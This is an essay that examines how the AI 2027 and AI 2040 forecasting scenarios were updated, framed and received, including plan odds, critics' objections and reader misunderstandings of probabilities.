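The timing of updates matters less. The AI Futures Project posted forecasts with later dates on 31 December 2025, and corrected "common misunderstandings" about them on 27 January, after headlines about a postponed apocalypse. Including a table in the update that compared each author's old and new dates for the same milestone might have prevented some of these misunderstandings. The team has since published updates roughly quarterly, though titles such as "Q2.5" suggest that the schedule is flexible.

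Forecasters can announce regular dates for updates and label any update in between as an extra. Regular dates would stop outsiders from suspecting that a forecaster updates only when the news is convenient. Extra updates are useful because AI news can come at any time, and it would make no sense to hold back a large change of mind for two months. All of this is judgement, apart from Tetlock's evidence that experts make excuses.

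### AI 2040 as a test

The remaining advice is to keep the forecast separate from the recommendation. AI 2027 mostly avoided recommending anything, and critics complained that it gave people nothing to do. AI 2040 was the team's response, so it gives some idea of what happens when the same forecasters design a scenario differently.

Its story has a chapter for most years. By 2028, AI is the biggest issue in the American election. In 2029, the president proposes a deal to China, which accepts, and both countries pause training while they find out where the world's AI chips are. Neither trusts the other, so inspectors check the data centres. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

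- slow down whenever safety requires it
- publish nearly all AI research
- let many companies and countries catch up
- keep progress reversible

In the scenario, China and America build new data centres where the other could easily attack them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that if the deal fails, the new computing power won't survive to speed up the race. In 2035, AIs match top human experts at everything, and development pauses while people and AIs work on alignment. Regulators begin to hand over control in 2040.

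Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote AI 2027, led the project, and Alexander contributed but isn't a listed co-author. Besides the later default date, the biggest change is that the text separates its recommendation from its predictions. According to Hamamoto, the website presents adopting Plan A as a recommendation and the consequences that follow as predictions. A supplement explains which parts are aspirational and which are realistic.

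The distinction between recommending and predicting is clear in principle but hard to follow in a story. Ngo called AI 2040 an "optimistic forecast" and said readers couldn't tell which events the authors wanted and which they included for realism. For example, Ngo would prefer a slower handover to AIs than the one in 2040, and Zvi says the authors would too. A reader who takes the story as a recommendation will conclude that the authors want the 2040 handover, when they only thought it likely. Zvi says many readers struggled with this and that there is no good solution, but marking each event in colour as "we want this" or "we expect this" would be a start. The supplement already contains this information.

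Writing the recommendation as a story also made it awkward to revise. Less than a month after publication, the team suggested that America might regulate its own companies first and then seek an international deal, which reverses the order in the story. The figures have changed too. In Alexander's launch-day summary, the citizen's dividend, a payment to every American adult, starts at $25,000 in 2033. Hamamoto found $45,000 in 2032 in the early October version. The site has a changelog, but anyone quoting a figure needs to say which version it came from.

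### Odds at the branch points

AI 2027 gave no odds for its committee vote. AI 2040 offers several choices in 2029 and estimates the chance of each. Hamamoto takes the following figures from a supplement by Lifland. The middle column gives the range of five authors' estimates, and the last column gives Lifland's median chance of a great future if America attempts the plan from early 2029.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of a great future if tried |
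|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | 8–15% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 10% |

There is also a Plan S, an indefinite halt, which the authors think might be better than Plan A but expect to collapse eventually.

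Publishing the table is far more honest than publishing the story alone. The table shows that the recommended path is unlikely and that all five authors think a race is the most probable outcome. With Lifland's 42%, the chance that America both adopts Plan A and gets a great future from it is only about 1% to 6%.

But readers can misunderstand numbers too. The first version of Hamamoto's guide gave 42% as the team's estimated chance of success, without separating it from the chance that anyone tries the plan. It also reported a criticism about employment falling to 12% as one about unemployment reaching 12%. Hamamoto later published a list of corrections. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, perhaps because this is a looser question. Kokotajlo also discussed with Lawfare why he had already changed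 his estimate.

Authors could reduce the confusion by expressing probabilities as counts of futures, such as "Out of 100 futures, perhaps 10 follow Plan A, and about 4 of those turn out very well." Similar wording greatly reduced mistakes in Tversky and Kahneman's heart-attack question, so this advice has some experimental support, though not for scenarios.

### One absurd premise

James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, favors faster growth but objects that AI 2040 depicts far too much of it. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) adapts a legal maxim under which jurors may disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness lied about one important fact. Under his version, "absurdum in uno, absurdum in omnibus", readers may treat the whole scenario as absurd if one premise is plainly absurd.

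The premise he has in mind is that the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, as it does in AI 2040. Hamamoto quotes Pethokoukis, who doubts there is a realistic scenario with such growth "that isn't really science fantasy" and notes that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. Growth of 50% over five years is about 8.4% a year. At 50% a year, the economy would be 7.6 times as large after five years.

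The maxim doesn't work as logic. A witness who lies about one thing may be lying about others, but a forecaster who is wrong about growth may still be right that governments can count chips. Zvi and others argue that the treaty would make sense even if AI spread through the economy much more slowly. That seems correct for verification and research transparency, but it is less true of the dividend, which depends on enormous growth and is meant to keep voters content while AIs take most of their jobs.

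Pethokoukis could make a better argument. If he is confident that 50% growth won't happen, he should doubt either that AIs as good as top experts are coming soon or that they would raise growth that much. If he is right, the treaty has little point. The authors would answer that past growth depended on a slowly growing supply of human workers, and that such AIs would change this. Calling the number absurd doesn't settle this disagreement about economics.

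Still, many people read the way he describes. A reader who can't judge claims about AI alignment can judge a claim about GDP, and will use it to decide how far to trust the rest. Alexander says the team moved the part about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because Washington policymakers might find it too weird. It kept the growth figures in the main text. Moving those too would have made the document more persuasive but would have hidden something the team believes, which is a bad habit for forecasters.

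A better remedy is to state which recommendations depend on the forecast. Beside the growth figure, the authors could have listed the recommendations they would keep if growth were only 5%. They say they are unsure of their economic model, but a sceptical economist can't tell from that whether the rest is worth reading. This advice also rests on judgement.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes a political version of the complaint. He acknowledges that AI 2040 is honest about its odds, including a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. But he argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He is right that AI 2040 doesn't test whether an American president would choose Plan A. It can still test what would happen if one did, which is useful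 because a plan that failed even with a wise president wouldn't be worth proposing.

### Whether the new design changed who accepted it

Most readers seem to have understood that AI 2040 is a recommendation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, says so at the start and then objects to the plan on its merits. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale, but it also noticed the optimism and asked Kokotajlo whether hope might persuade people better than fear. He said the aim was careful analysis and that the team would probably annoy many people through "clumsy framing".

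Not everyone read that far. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok dismissed the plan as another call to pause and work out what to do. Larsen asked whether he had read it, since it recommends moving quickly to AIs as capable as top experts and pausing only then. Tabarrok replied that its first principle is to buy time. Both descriptions are accurate, but the shorter one spreads more easily. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 summarized AI 2040 for the many people who they thought should read it but wouldn't because of its length. The team added its own one-page summary in September, two months after publication.

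The camps mostly kept their positions. Naam, who doubts that a rapid takeoff is possible, called the proposed restrictions on computing "profoundly authoritarian", though he accepted that the authors meant to avoid that. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that the scenario seemed so implausible to him that he didn't know where to start. A label at the top of a page won't close the chasm he described between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't.

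Plan A drew some favorable responses from people nearer the middle. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that it would work but called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, didn't agree with all of it but liked its emphasis on transparency and on spreading the technology widely. The blogger Andy Masley, an early reviewer, said he had no idea whether the premises were true but was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in the reasoning that followed. The same people would probably have responded less warmly to a pure forecast of doom, but three comments in a round-up by a sympathetic blogger aren't much evidence.

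Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the most informative case because he responded to both AI 2027 and AI 2040. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik (2025) summarised that scenario as predicting superhuman AI by 2027 and then either utopia or annihilation by 2030. He mainly objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In 2026 he was more sympathetic to AI 2040. He praised it for supporting open-source AI and for trying not to concentrate power, and wanted to "cut some slack to people who are trying".

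Vitalik still didn't side with AI 2040. He said he would be close to its position if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, and close to its detractors' if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, but he didn't know which was true. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make a slowdown more acceptable. The changed design seems to have made him more sympathetic and his disagreement more precise, without changing his view of the main question. It may deserve less credit than that, because AI had advanced a great deal between his two responses.

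Researchers could test this properly with an existing scenario. They could randomly give each reader a version with the odds at the top, in a footnote or not at all, and then ask by what date the authors think there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Because that question has a correct answer, it would measure misreading directly, regardless of readers' own beliefs about AI.
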